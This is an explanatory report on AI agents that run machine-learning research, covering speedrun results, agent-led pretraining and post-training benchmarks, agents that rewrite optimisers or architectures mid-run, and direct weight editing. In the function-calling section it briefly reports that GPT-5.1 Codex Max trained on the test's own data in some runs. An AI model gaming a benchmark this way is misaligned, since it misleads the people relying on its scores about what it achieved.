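The final results overstate Fable 5's lead over Opus 5, because Fable 5 ran for three times as long. After 24 hours they were 35 steps apart, which is less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model at that point. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one. The ranking of neighbouring models could therefore change in a repeat, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be reversed. The number of experiments doesn't explain that gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran the most.

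GPT-5.5 did better in the spring test, where it reached 2,950 steps, than in August, where it reached 3,234. The comparison is rough because in the spring it had far more time and computing power, as well as other people's submissions to build on. In August, no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and all of the winning techniques resembled published ones.

### What the best agents did differently

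The agents found broadly similar improvements in August. They rescaled gradients more carefully before each step and put upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates. They also kept the learning rate high for longer before lowering it. Some averaged the weights from the last part of training, which reduces the noise from individual batches.

Prime Intellect attributes most of the difference between models to how each ran experiments. Weaker agents tended to reject a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or to blame the idea when their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalisation method because of its own scaling errors. Weaker agents also discarded gains too small to set a record by themselves, though several small gains can add up to one.

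Stronger agents repeated borderline experiments with three seeds and used eight only when a recipe seemed likely to pass. They also retested old edits after changing the recipe, since an edit that did nothing before might now help. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tuned. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had contributed to its previous record, because a new normalisation step had made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone. The autoresearch rule would have discarded those changes. One of Fable 5's late retests saved 31 steps.

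Many agents also studied the noise. A model's final loss depends slightly on the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Prime Intellect's rulebook gave an estimate of this variation that was somewhat too high, and 62 of about 100 runs measured it themselves. In 42 runs, the agent went on to discover that even the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. This second source of noise is much smaller. Roughly,

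loss = effect of the recipe + effect of the seed + processor noise

If an agent trains two recipes from the same seed and subtracts one loss from the other, much of the seed's effect cancels. The agent can then detect a smaller improvement with the same number of runs. Several agents redesigned their experiments to compare recipes this way.

Some agents tested an idea outside the training program before spending time on it. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients for Muon's polynomial, since the standard ones leave the singular values of the update scattered between about 0.68 and 1.13. In a small simulation, it found coefficients that brought them all within 0.1% of 1. When it trained a model with these coefficients, the loss rose slightly, from 3.28684 to 3.28895, so it dropped the idea.

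### What an improvement costs

A speedrun also lets researchers compare agents with people on cost. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun currently costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR proposes plotting performance against spending for both people and agents, and defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people become better value. Agents usually make quick early progress and then slow down, so an agent may be better value than people on a small budget but not on a large one.

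Prime Intellect notes that METR has tried six agents on the main speedrun, limiting each to five days and $10,000, including graphics processors. At the price METR puts on improvements made by humans, an agent that spends the full $10,000 has to deliver an improvement of about 4% to break even. This price suits code that is already well tuned. On untuned code, the first few per cent would probably cost much less, whether a person or an agent does the work.

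Results also depend on the version of the contest. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology. Agents in this test get about 2.7 days on eight H100s, without internet access, and recover less than 10% of five months of human progress. That is far below Fable 5's 82%, but the two tests have different time limits and measure progress against different periods of human work.

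### From recipes to whole models

*SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) is a small-scale study that connects a text-prediction score with practical ability. Chai trained coding models from scratch on recordings of coding agents at work. The training recipe, which Chai calls the swarm recipe, came from a search that Chai classifies as "autoresearch". The search's score was bits per byte, computed only on the commands and edits that agents wrote in 495 held-out sessions. Chai tested the models on real software problems only after the search ended.

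The smallest model, with 22.8 million weights excluding its vocabulary table, solved 3 of 91 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real faults in open-source software. A model with 905 million weights, trained the same way, solved 34. Chai used no general pretraining or teacher model, but coding agents produced the training recordings, so these small models still had examples of skilled behaviour to copy.

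PreTrainBench, a benchmark from December 2026, sets a larger version of this task. An agent gets 16 H100s and 24 hours to train a language model from scratch, and the benchmark compares the result with models that people made.

The start-up Mirendil (2026) reports a much larger project, in which one researcher, directing agents, pretrained a competitive coding model, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. The project began with an empty code repository and general open-source libraries such as PyTorch, according to *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026). The training data came from GitHub, web pages and other public sources. Mirendil did not buy datasets, generate synthetic text or train on another model's output.

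The agents did more than 99% of the coding, debugging and troubleshooting. The researcher set the direction, checked the results and stepped in at key points. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the agents ran the experiments, and the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Those decisions separated strong agents from weak ones in the speedrun. Mirendil does not describe the project as fully autonomous.

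Mirendil tested how well the model predicts code from seven repositories that were not in its training data. On average, it ranked second, behind Kimi K3 and ahead of several other large models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and GLM-5.3. The test did not measure how well the model writes software. Mirendil has since post-trained the model into Fern, which can take in up to 10 million tokens at once.

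The project had no comparison team, so it doesn't show how long the same researcher would have needed without agents, or how much the result depended on that researcher's experience. Mirendil's founders had unusually relevant backgrounds. One of them, Harsh Mehta, had started and led an effort at Anthropic to automate AI research. In October 2026, Mirendil was training two larger models in the same family, one 80% complete and the other 19%, and both were improving at the rate it had expected for their size.

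## Can agents turn a base model into a useful one?

A research agent can post-train a small base model well enough to beat the developer's own post-trained version on a single narrow test. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that, by October 2026, a team of four agents had also matched a developer's general-purpose version on the average of six tests. A program could check the answers on all six, so it is still unclear whether agents can build a good everyday assistant.

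### How PostTrainBench scores an agent

PostTrainBench supplied most of the early evidence. Each run pairs one of four base models with one of seven tests, so assessing one agent takes 28 runs. The agent has ten hours on one H100 to raise the model's score on that test, and it starts without code, training data or settings. The base models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Rank and colleagues ran the full set three times for the leading agents.

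The table shows the average scores of the four models in March 2026, before and after post-training by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5-mini graded the writing and the health advice, and a program checked the other five tests.

| Test | Task | Base models (%) | After Opus 4.6 (%) | Makers' versions (%) | Gap closed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Function calls | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% | 0.075 |
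| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% | 0.225 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% | 0.094 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Health conversations | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% | 0.184 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% | 0.106 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% | 0.227 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% | 0.090 |

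The overall score is a weighted average. For each test,

w = 1 ÷ (maker's score − base score)

and dividing each w by the sum of all seven makes the weights add up to 1. The gap is 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 on function calling, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much. Closing the whole gap on any test is worth the same amount, about 6.2 points. The formula therefore amounts to

overall score = 7.5 + 43.6 × average share of the gap closed

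because the base models score 7.5% overall and the makers' versions score 51.1%. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap on average and scored 23.2%.

Function calling and GPQA account for about 60% of that gain. On GPQA, the base models scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing because they often failed to answer in the required form. Opus 4.6 brought them to 25.5%, which added 3.8 points to the overall score, but a model could gain all of those points by guessing in the required form, without learning any science.

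Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Putting worked examples in the prompt, with no training, scored 18.1%. They think reaching 50% will probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's output, or new methods.

Scores rose quickly with each new model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later. In the version Rank and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, the best agent scored 27.9%, closing 47% of the gap.

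### Ten hours with Gemma-3-4B

In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to raise Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval. It wrote a list of seven tasks, tested the base model on 20 problems and found that the model solved none. It then searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote a program for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA.

The agent planned two passes over 203,178 examples, which was far too many. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, training was 38% complete and needed an estimated nine more hours. Then the command timed out. The agent could have avoided this by checking the training program's time estimate in the first few minutes.

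With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size and made a single pass. This time the training finished, but the test crashed. Gemma 3 also accepts images, so the software looked for an image-processing file that was missing from the agent's folder. The agent worked this out from the error message and copied the file from the original model. The trained model then solved 43 of 150 problems (28.7%).

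The agent trained the model once more, with two passes over 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 56 of 150, or 37.3%. At one point during this last stage, it had 48 minutes left. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model calls, plus up to $30 for the processor. The agent recovered well from both failures, but it had spent 61% of its time on training that never finished.

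### Mostly supervised fine-tuning

Rank and colleagues examined the training programs the agents wrote. The agents could use any method, and every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. The agents tried DPO only once. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always after a round of supervised fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%.

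Their method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each answer a reward, and the update depends on how each reward compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer to a question gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that question. A base model that never solves a competition problem therefore needs to learn from examples first. GRPO is also slow because the model has to write many answers for every update, which makes it hard to fit into ten hours on one processor.

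Sonnet 4.6 had the highest HumanEval score of any agent, 42.4%, but scored 16.4% overall. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 isn't a fair test of reinforcement learning, because Opus 4.6 is a more capable model and Sonnet 4.6 had only one run per task.

Agents varied more in how many weights they trained. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro updated all the weights in about two thirds of its tasks. Kimi K2.5 often used a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at 4 bits each.

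Most agents wrote several versions of their training program. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight per task, and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. The new versions changed the data, the formatting or the hyperparameters, but rarely the method. Zhou and colleagues cite a separate analysis of PostTrainBench runs, which also found that agents rarely changed strategy between attempts.

### Time, effort and scaffold

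Agents made part of their gain in the first hour, reaching 10 to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Many agents stopped before their time ran out, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped after two or three hours. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

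Raising reasoning effort from medium to high increased GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8% to 17.8%, with 2.8 times as many tokens used. The same change lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score from 19.7% to 17.2%. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer reasoning filled GPT-5.1 Codex Max's context window, so the scaffold had to summarise earlier work more often and lost detail.

The scaffold made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's Codex but only 7.7% with OpenCode, barely above the untrained models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.1% with Google's tool and 14.9% with OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% with either Claude Code or OpenCode. Even with Claude Code, Qwen3 Max scored only 7.4%. Many of its runs ended early without a usable model, though its model calls cost about $910, more than any other agent's.

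AutoTrainess, the set of ready-made procedures described earlier, addresses mistakes that agents make when they have only a command line. An agent may pack training examples together incorrectly, or use a chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's) that does not match the model. These mistakes spoil the data or crash the program. In Yu and colleagues' tests, AutoTrainess added 3.7 points to the score of GPT-5.4 with Codex. But their score for GPT-5.4 with Codex alone was 3 points higher than the 20.2% that Rank and colleagues measured, a difference almost as large as the gain from AutoTrainess.

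EvoTrainer, from June 2026, works on reinforcement learning for models that act as agents. It revises the training software and the model together, whereas AutoTrainess uses procedures that its developers wrote in advance. Zhou and colleagues class EvoTrainer with systems that search only one part of the post-training process.

### Specialists and general assistants

In three cases, an agent's model beat the version released by the model's developer. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's release. Another run brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's version, which had been trained partly for function calling. On GPQA, an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. This difference may be luck, since a score on 448 questions has a standard error of about two points.

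The two function-calling results are much larger. One reason for caution is that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on this test's own data in some other runs, though Rank and colleagues use a checker to catch such cases. Results on this test also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 41 points.

Even a fair win on function calling does not make a model a good assistant. Google trained its version of Gemma for conversation, reasoning, code, many languages and safety, while the agent trained its version for one test. Training hard on one task can make a model worse at others, and the benchmark would not detect this because it scores each model only on the test it was trained for. An agent's overall score covers 28 models, each trained for one test, so a score of 51.1% would not show that the agent had built a single assistant as good as the makers' versions.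 The writing test is probably the closest of the seven to everyday use, and in the March results no agent closed more than about 13% of the gap on it.

The later leaders of the public leaderboard, which the research group Epoch AI also tracks, were specialists too. In August 2026, the company Intology reported that its system Locus led PostTrainBench. The newsletter highlearningrate (2026) reported in *Locus, Copilot Workloads, Cloudflare Computer, GPT-Live* that Locus, with a larger budget, also beat the official post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B. Locus runs many experiments in parallel over several days, but Zhou and colleagues note that it still trains a separate model for each test. Intology has put one Locus-trained model into use through the software company Bubble.

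### Building a reinforcement-learning pipeline

Agents could do well on PostTrainBench without reinforcement learning, so their scores there are weak evidence of whether they can set it up. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with six tasks. The easiest use a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. The hardest require a closed loop in which the model acts in an environment, the program records and scores its actions, and the updated model acts again. To build this loop, the agent has to make the environment, scoring, text generation and training work together.

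The largest success came on ALFWorld, a text game in which a model does household tasks by typing commands, such as to open a drawer or pick up a plate. One agent gave its model a round of supervised fine-tuning and then used GRPO on fresh attempts at the game, and the score rose from 5.97 to 93.28. On DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions by searching, the gain was 2.75 points, within the noise.

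Chen and colleagues tried five agent systems and six language models. The choice of language model mattered a great deal on the interactive tasks, where the improvement with one scaffold ranged from almost nothing to 78 points. ALFWorld was the only one of the six tasks on which this kind of reinforcement learning gave the best final result. On the other five, supervised methods did best within the fixed budget. The agents' preference for supervised fine-tuning on PostTrainBench may therefore have been sensible for ten hours of work.

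### Athanor: four agents and one general model

Athanor removes several of these limits. Zhou and colleagues gave each of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight graphics processors and asked them to improve one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, across six abilities at once. The agents worked for 104 hours and used 3,086 processor-hours, about eleven times as many as all 28 PostTrainBench runs together. They could use 447 public datasets but could not call or download any other model.

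Unlike PostTrainBench, Athanor supplied starter code, including programs for supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and averaging models. Separate software ran the jobs, saved the results and notified each agent when a job finished. The agents chose the data, the methods and the settings, and could rewrite the starter code.

The agents could test their models as often as they liked on six development tests. Zhou and colleagues also had six sealed tests, which the agents did not know existed. Each sealed test measured the same ability as one of the development tests but used different material. For example, the development set had programming problems from 2024 and the sealed set had problems from 2025. Before the agents started, a program removed training examples that overlapped with either set.

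The table gives the sealed scores. Qwen released both of the comparison models, and the Thinking version writes out long reasoning before it answers.

| Ability | Base model | Agents' model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Code | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
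| Instruction following | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

The agents' model matched the Instruct release, with a 95% interval for the difference of −2.0 to +2.6 points. Zhou and colleagues took these measurements after the campaign, with a longer limit on answers, because the original limit often cut off models that reason at length. Under the original rules, the agents' model scored 46.7 and the Instruct release 48.0, a difference that is also too small to show which model is better.

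The starter code explains only part of the result. With its default settings, it produced a model that scored 20.4 on the sealed tests under the original rules, compared with 8.7 for the base model. The agents' work closed most of the remaining gap.

### How the agents reached that score

The winning model went through four stages. The scores here are averages on the development tests under the original rules. The base model scored 16.1 and the Instruct release scored 66.4.

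1. Supervised fine-tuning. Each agent put together 300,000 to 600,000 examples and made one pass over them. Agent 3's model scored 49.7.
2. GRPO, with rewards from simple rules. Agent 4's model reached 61.7.
3. Averaging the weights of several agents' models. The best result was 65.5.
4. Self-distillation. The agents had the model write four answers to each problem, kept the shortest correct one and trained on those. The final model scored 66.1.

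The evaluator used greedy decoding on five of the six tests, so the model always output its most probable next token. At the second stage, Agent 3 found that greedy decoding often made its model repeat itself until it hit the length limit. On the programming test, 351 of 511 answers hit the limit, and 331 of those were loops. Of the answers the model did finish, 90% were right.

Ordinary GRPO did not fix the looping. It trains on answers sampled with some randomness, which rarely loop, so the model was rarely penalised for looping. Agent 3 rewrote the program so that each training answer had a one-in-four chance of being decoded greedily. Suppose three sampled answers to a question are correct and one greedy answer loops. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives each correct answer an advantage of about +0.58 and the looping answer about −1.73, so training pushes the model away from looping.

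Loops on a small validation set fell from 86 to 18, and Agent 3's score on the development tests rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Agent 3 had also rebuilt its set of training problems, so the greedy answers may not explain the whole gain. But Agent 1 copied the greedy-answer change and gained 4.3 points in 25 training steps.

The third stage needed no training at all. Let R₁, R₃ and R₄ be the weights of models from Agents 1, 3 and 4. Agent 4 averaged them:

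M = 0.25R₁ + 0.25R₃ + 0.5R₄

Agent 3 then moved 20% further from the base model in the same direction:

base + 1.2 × (M − base) = 0.3R₁ + 0.3R₃ + 0.6R₄ − 0.2 × base

The average scored 63.3. The extrapolated model scored 64.0, doing better on logic and slightly worse on knowledge. Agent 4 adopted the idea with a different mixture and a factor of 1.3, and reached 65.5.

The agents could read each other's files, but none used a teammate's model until hour 15.8, when a human operator told them that only the team's best submission would count. The first agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later. After hour 21, every new best model combined the work of several agents. Zhou and colleagues did not run a campaign without sharing, so it isn't clear how much the teamwork added.

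### Where the agents fell short

All four agents chose the same public dataset within the first hour, and it made up 76 to 87% of the public examples in their first mixtures. None compared it with another source under equal conditions. Two alternative mixtures later did worse, and the agents dropped each after one round of experiments. They checked the length, format and difficulty of their data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct. One agent noticed answers that looked like noise and planned a filter, but never ran it.

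The shared dataset also weakens the rule against using other models, because its publishers generated it with a stronger model. Qwen likewise trained its own small models on the output of larger ones. So the agents showed they could turn public data into a competitive model, but much of the skill in that data came from other language models.

The campaign cost about $11,800 at rental prices, including only $1,074 for the agents' model calls. The team reached a development score of 60 after about $2,400 and spent roughly $8,000 on the last six points. Agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs, so faster agents would have saved little. More varied ideas might have helped more. The gains of the last two days came from merging closely related models and training them on their own answers, with no new source of data.

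Many of the model's answers were too long, so the agents kept the shortest correct ones for self-distillation. This did not reduce the share of answers to logic puzzles that hit the length limit. That share was 17.4% before this stage and between 17.5% and 18.9% afterwards for the four agents' final models. The model almost never solved the largest puzzles, so it had few correct answers to learn from.

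The equal averages also depend on which abilities the tests include. Without the household tasks, the agents' model would trail the Instruct release by 1.2 points on the sealed tests, or by 4.2 under the original rules. Neither set includes creative writing or health conversations, which were among the agents' weaker areas on PostTrainBench. Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign, with one small base model and four copies of the same agent. RSI Arena, a contest from September 2026, comes closer to testing whether people would want to use the result. Its ten agents each post-train the same 30-billion-weight base model, and people say which finished models they prefer.

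## What happens when agents change a network mid-training or edit its weights directly?

An autoresearch agent waits for each run to finish before it edits the code for the next one. In autumn 2026, researchers experimented with letting some agents change the optimiser or the network during a run, and letting one edit the finished weights without any training. These agents don't need a new run for every idea, but their work is harder for other people to repeat or check.

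### OPAL: rewriting the optimiser during the run

Engineers sometimes adjust the learning rate of a large run by hand while they watch the loss. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave that job to Claude Opus 5.5. In their system, OPAL, the agent can rewrite two programs at 50 to 200 points during a run. `updater.py` turns the gradients into weight changes at every step, and `analysis.py` sends the agent measurements of how training is going.

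The raw weights and gradients would overflow the agent's context, so the agent sees only the statistics it has programmed `analysis.py` to compute. One useful statistic is the cosine between two consecutive gradients, g₁ and g₂:

cosine = (g₁ · g₂) ÷ (|g₁| |g₂|)

A negative value suggests that the last step went too far, because the new gradient points partly back the way the weights came. One agent training an image generator measured about −0.22 in the module that gives the network its current stage of generation. The agent cut that module's learning rate to 0.3 of the official value and then to 0.15.

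The agent can give each group of weights its own update rule, learning rate, momentum and numerical precision. In a language-model run, it noticed that values in the token embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) had magnitudes around 15. In that range, the 16-bit format that stored them can only represent values 0.0625 apart, so an update of less than half that size is lost to rounding. As the learning rate fell, rounding would have erased more of the updates. The agent switched only that table to more precise arithmetic.

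OPAL can also run experiments during training. While training an image model called RAEv2-B, the agent used 1.5 times the official learning rate, then 2 times, then 1.5 again, for a few hundred updates each. The loss fell faster at the higher rate, so the agent adopted it. Returning to the first rate matters because progress usually slows as training continues, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make any later setting look worse.

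The table compares OPAL with fixed recipes. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images. Lower is better on both measures.

| Task | Measure | Fixed recipe | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic text, official recipe | Bits per sentence | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Amharic text, best learning rate of four | Bits per sentence | 80.89 | 80.73 |
| LightningDiT-XL/1 images, with guidance | FID | 2.18 | 1.83 |
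| RAEv2-B images | FID | 3.39 | 3.19 |

OPAL started from the fixed recipe in each row. The Amharic results suggest that the official learning rate was a poor choice, since trying four others gained slightly more than OPAL did. That search took four full runs, though, while OPAL took one. Starting from the best of the four rates, OPAL gained only another 0.16 bits.

Bai and colleagues also tested five recipes from the NanoGPT speedrun's optimiser track on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text, and on English with a quarter of the usual batch size. OPAL matched or beat the best of the five in each case. Its gains were smaller on the track's original task, a short run that people had already tuned heavily.

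In a separate test, Bai and colleagues inserted four stretches of random images and labels into an image classifier's training data, a problem that OPAL's starting recipe was not designed to handle. OPAL lost 50 and 66 points of accuracy in the first two stretches, about as much as the fixed optimisers. The agent then wrote a gate that held back any batch with an unusually high loss. OPAL lost 12 points in the third stretch and none in the fourth, while fixed optimisers with their own protections still lost 28 to 76 points each time.

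Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments once and a few of them three times, so the small differences, such as the 0.16 bits, could be chance. They also report the results of whole runs without isolating the effect of each edit, so nobody knows which of the LightningDiT agent's 13 rewrites of its programs produced the better images.

The agent's roughly 100 decisions in the LightningDiT run cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the GPUs. When training stopped for every decision, runs took 1.30 to 4.39 times as long as they did without an agent. When training continued while the agent made its decisions, they took 1.01 to 1.14 times as long.

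That saving makes a run harder to repeat, because when an edit takes effect depends on how quickly the agent replies. In the Amharic task, edits typically arrived 65 updates late. The LightningDiT agent wrote the same diagnostics three times because its first two answers arrived too late to use. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes a similar agent that pauses training for each decision, so a slow reply delays the run but can't change which update an edit applies to.

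Another team can replay an OPAL run only if it has every version of `updater.py` and the step at which each took effect, as with any recipe that changes partway through training. Even then, the replay would repeat the agent's decisions without testing whether the agent would make equally good ones again.

### doubleAI: adding code to a network as it learns

OPAL does not change the network's architecture. The agent in *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the AI company doubleAI, can change the architecture as well as the data, the objective and the update rule. doubleAI concentrates on what it calls code layers, small programs that the agent writes and inserts into the network.

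In a nanochat run, the agent adds a layer in four steps:

1. It examines the network's internal state for something the network needs but has not learned to compute. Its main tool is a measure of this unmet demand that doubleAI calls the phantom gradient. The agent devised the measure itself.
2. It writes several candidate programs and ranks them by how well they meet the demand.
3. It inserts the best one as a new layer.
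4. Training continues. Gradient descent adjusts the rest of the network and also learns how much to rely on the new layer.

One of these layers lets the network correct itself using its own recent errors. It computes gradients while the model is reading, without the usual backward pass through the network. This is possible because each new token in a text shows whether the previous prediction was right. In the simplest version of the idea, h is the network's last hidden vector at an earlier position, U is the matrix that turns h into a score for every token, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with a 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is then

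∂loss/∂h = Uᵀ(p − y)

Suppose the model gave "Monday" a probability of 70% and "Tuesday" 20%, and the next word in the text was "Tuesday". The entries of p − y are +0.7 for Monday and −0.8 for Tuesday. If the layer subtracts a fraction of this gradient from the hidden vectors that follow, Tuesday becomes more likely in the rest of the text and Monday less likely. The weights stay the same, so the correction disappears when the text ends.

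A layer like this needs careful review. It must use only tokens that the model has already read. If a mistake shifted it by one position, it would have access to the token it was supposed to predict, and the loss would fall sharply because of the leak. Ordinary layers come from well-tested libraries, but a reviewer would have to check each code layer individually. Even doubleAI calls some of them "alien".

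doubleAI's largest reported gain is on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of classical algorithms written out as text. A transformer, the usual design for language models, handled the input sizes in its training data but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy on those sizes from 33% to 79%. The benchmark suits the method, because every task in it has an exact solution that a programmer could write down. doubleAI accepts that most of the statistical patterns in a large body of text can't be written as rules.

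In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the agent and modified itself by adding a layer that reads its hidden states. Its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. Competitions like these have only a few dozen problems, so the gain is only a few more correct answers.

doubleAI describes all of these results as early. It also found that layers added during training behave differently from the same layers present from the start. Another team therefore can't assume that copying the final architecture and training it from scratch will reproduce the model. It also needs to know when each layer went in and what state the network was in at the time.

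### How GPT-6 Astra found its edit

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, better at mathematics by editing its weights directly, without any training. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

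Astra had practice problems and could inspect the weights in Python. It could also request up to 50 runs of the model, each of which could cover hundreds of problems. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that Astra took 158 turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to an outage. The task in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, bans gradients, optimisers and any fitting of weights to targets, and scores the result on held-out problems.

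Most of Qwen's wrong answers had little to do with mathematics. On 93% of attempts, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Qwen's documentation warns of these loops, and the prompt mentioned them as a possible problem, according to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. Astra still had to work out how to stop them:

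1. It read Qwen's answers and confirmed that looping was a serious problem.
2. It wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition. From the network's internal activity on each, it calculated a direction u that separates the two.
3. It identified two layers, 15 and 19, where it could push the network away from repetition.
4. It edited 64 columns of one matrix in each layer. Every column has 1,024 numbers, so it changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

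Each column w is what one neuron adds to the network's running state when it is active. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, give the exact edit, in which u has length 1:

new w = w − 6(u · w)u

Taking the product of both sides with u shows the effect:

u · (new w) = u · w − 6(u · w) = −5(u · w)

A neuron that used to push the network towards repetition now pushes it away from repetition five times as hard. Subtracting the direction once would only have cancelled the push.

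Wang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to activation steering, an established technique that pushes a network's internal activity along a chosen direction. Here, the strength of the push depends on how active the 64 neurons are. Astra's best idea may have been to calculate u from short invented texts, which worked substantially better than calculating it from Qwen's real answers.

Simpler methods can also make the edit. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) found that Astra took about eight hours and 28 of its requests to choose which weights to change and by how much. A standard optimisation method did this in a couple of calculations, each taking about a minute, and changed only an eighth as many weights. But Barry already knew from Astra's work what to fix. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits found with ordinary gradients also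 stop the loops.

### Did the edit add ability?

Yang and colleagues tested whether Qwen had learned to solve new problems or had only become able to finish those it could already solve. They rebuilt Astra's edit exactly and compared it with changes to how the unedited model generates text. The simplest change was to turn off thinking mode, so that the model answers without reasoning at length first.

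| Setting | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.6 | 13.7 | 30,900 |
| Unedited, more random sampling | 17.6 | 33.2 | 29,600 |
| Unedited, thinking off | 48.6 | 58.1 | 8,300 |
| Astra's edit | 51.7 | 67.6 | 21,900 |

Turning off thinking recovered 93% of the edit's gain on MATH-500 without changing a single weight.

A higher average could still include some newly solvable problems, so Yang and colleagues looked at the 426 problems on which the unedited model looped in all four attempts. They gave it 32 more attempts at each, using eight ways to reduce looping, and it still failed on 101. The edited model solved 36 of those 101 with 32 attempts at each. But the unedited model solved 55 of them when it got another 32 attempts at each with thinking off. These results therefore show no sign that the edit added ability. However, this test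 could miss a modest gain on MATH-500, and it didn't clearly detect the gain from training the same model on a stronger model's solutions.

The edit makes a single answer more reliable. The edited model scored 3.1 points higher than thinking off on MATH-500 and 9.5 points higher on GSM8K, but it used many more tokens. A majority vote over four shorter answers with thinking off scored 56.1% on MATH-500 while using no more tokens than one answer from the edited model. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the edited model still beat voting by at least 5.5 points.

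Takehi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) describes their test on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Astra could raise the model's score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Astra did create new abilities in much smaller networks. It wrote the weights of a network that averages 517 points in a version of the video game Breakout, compared with 25 for a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. Maier explains that Astra first worked out a strategy, to calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. It did not have to understand weights that training had produced. Maier notes that the experiment lacks an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as an ordinary program.

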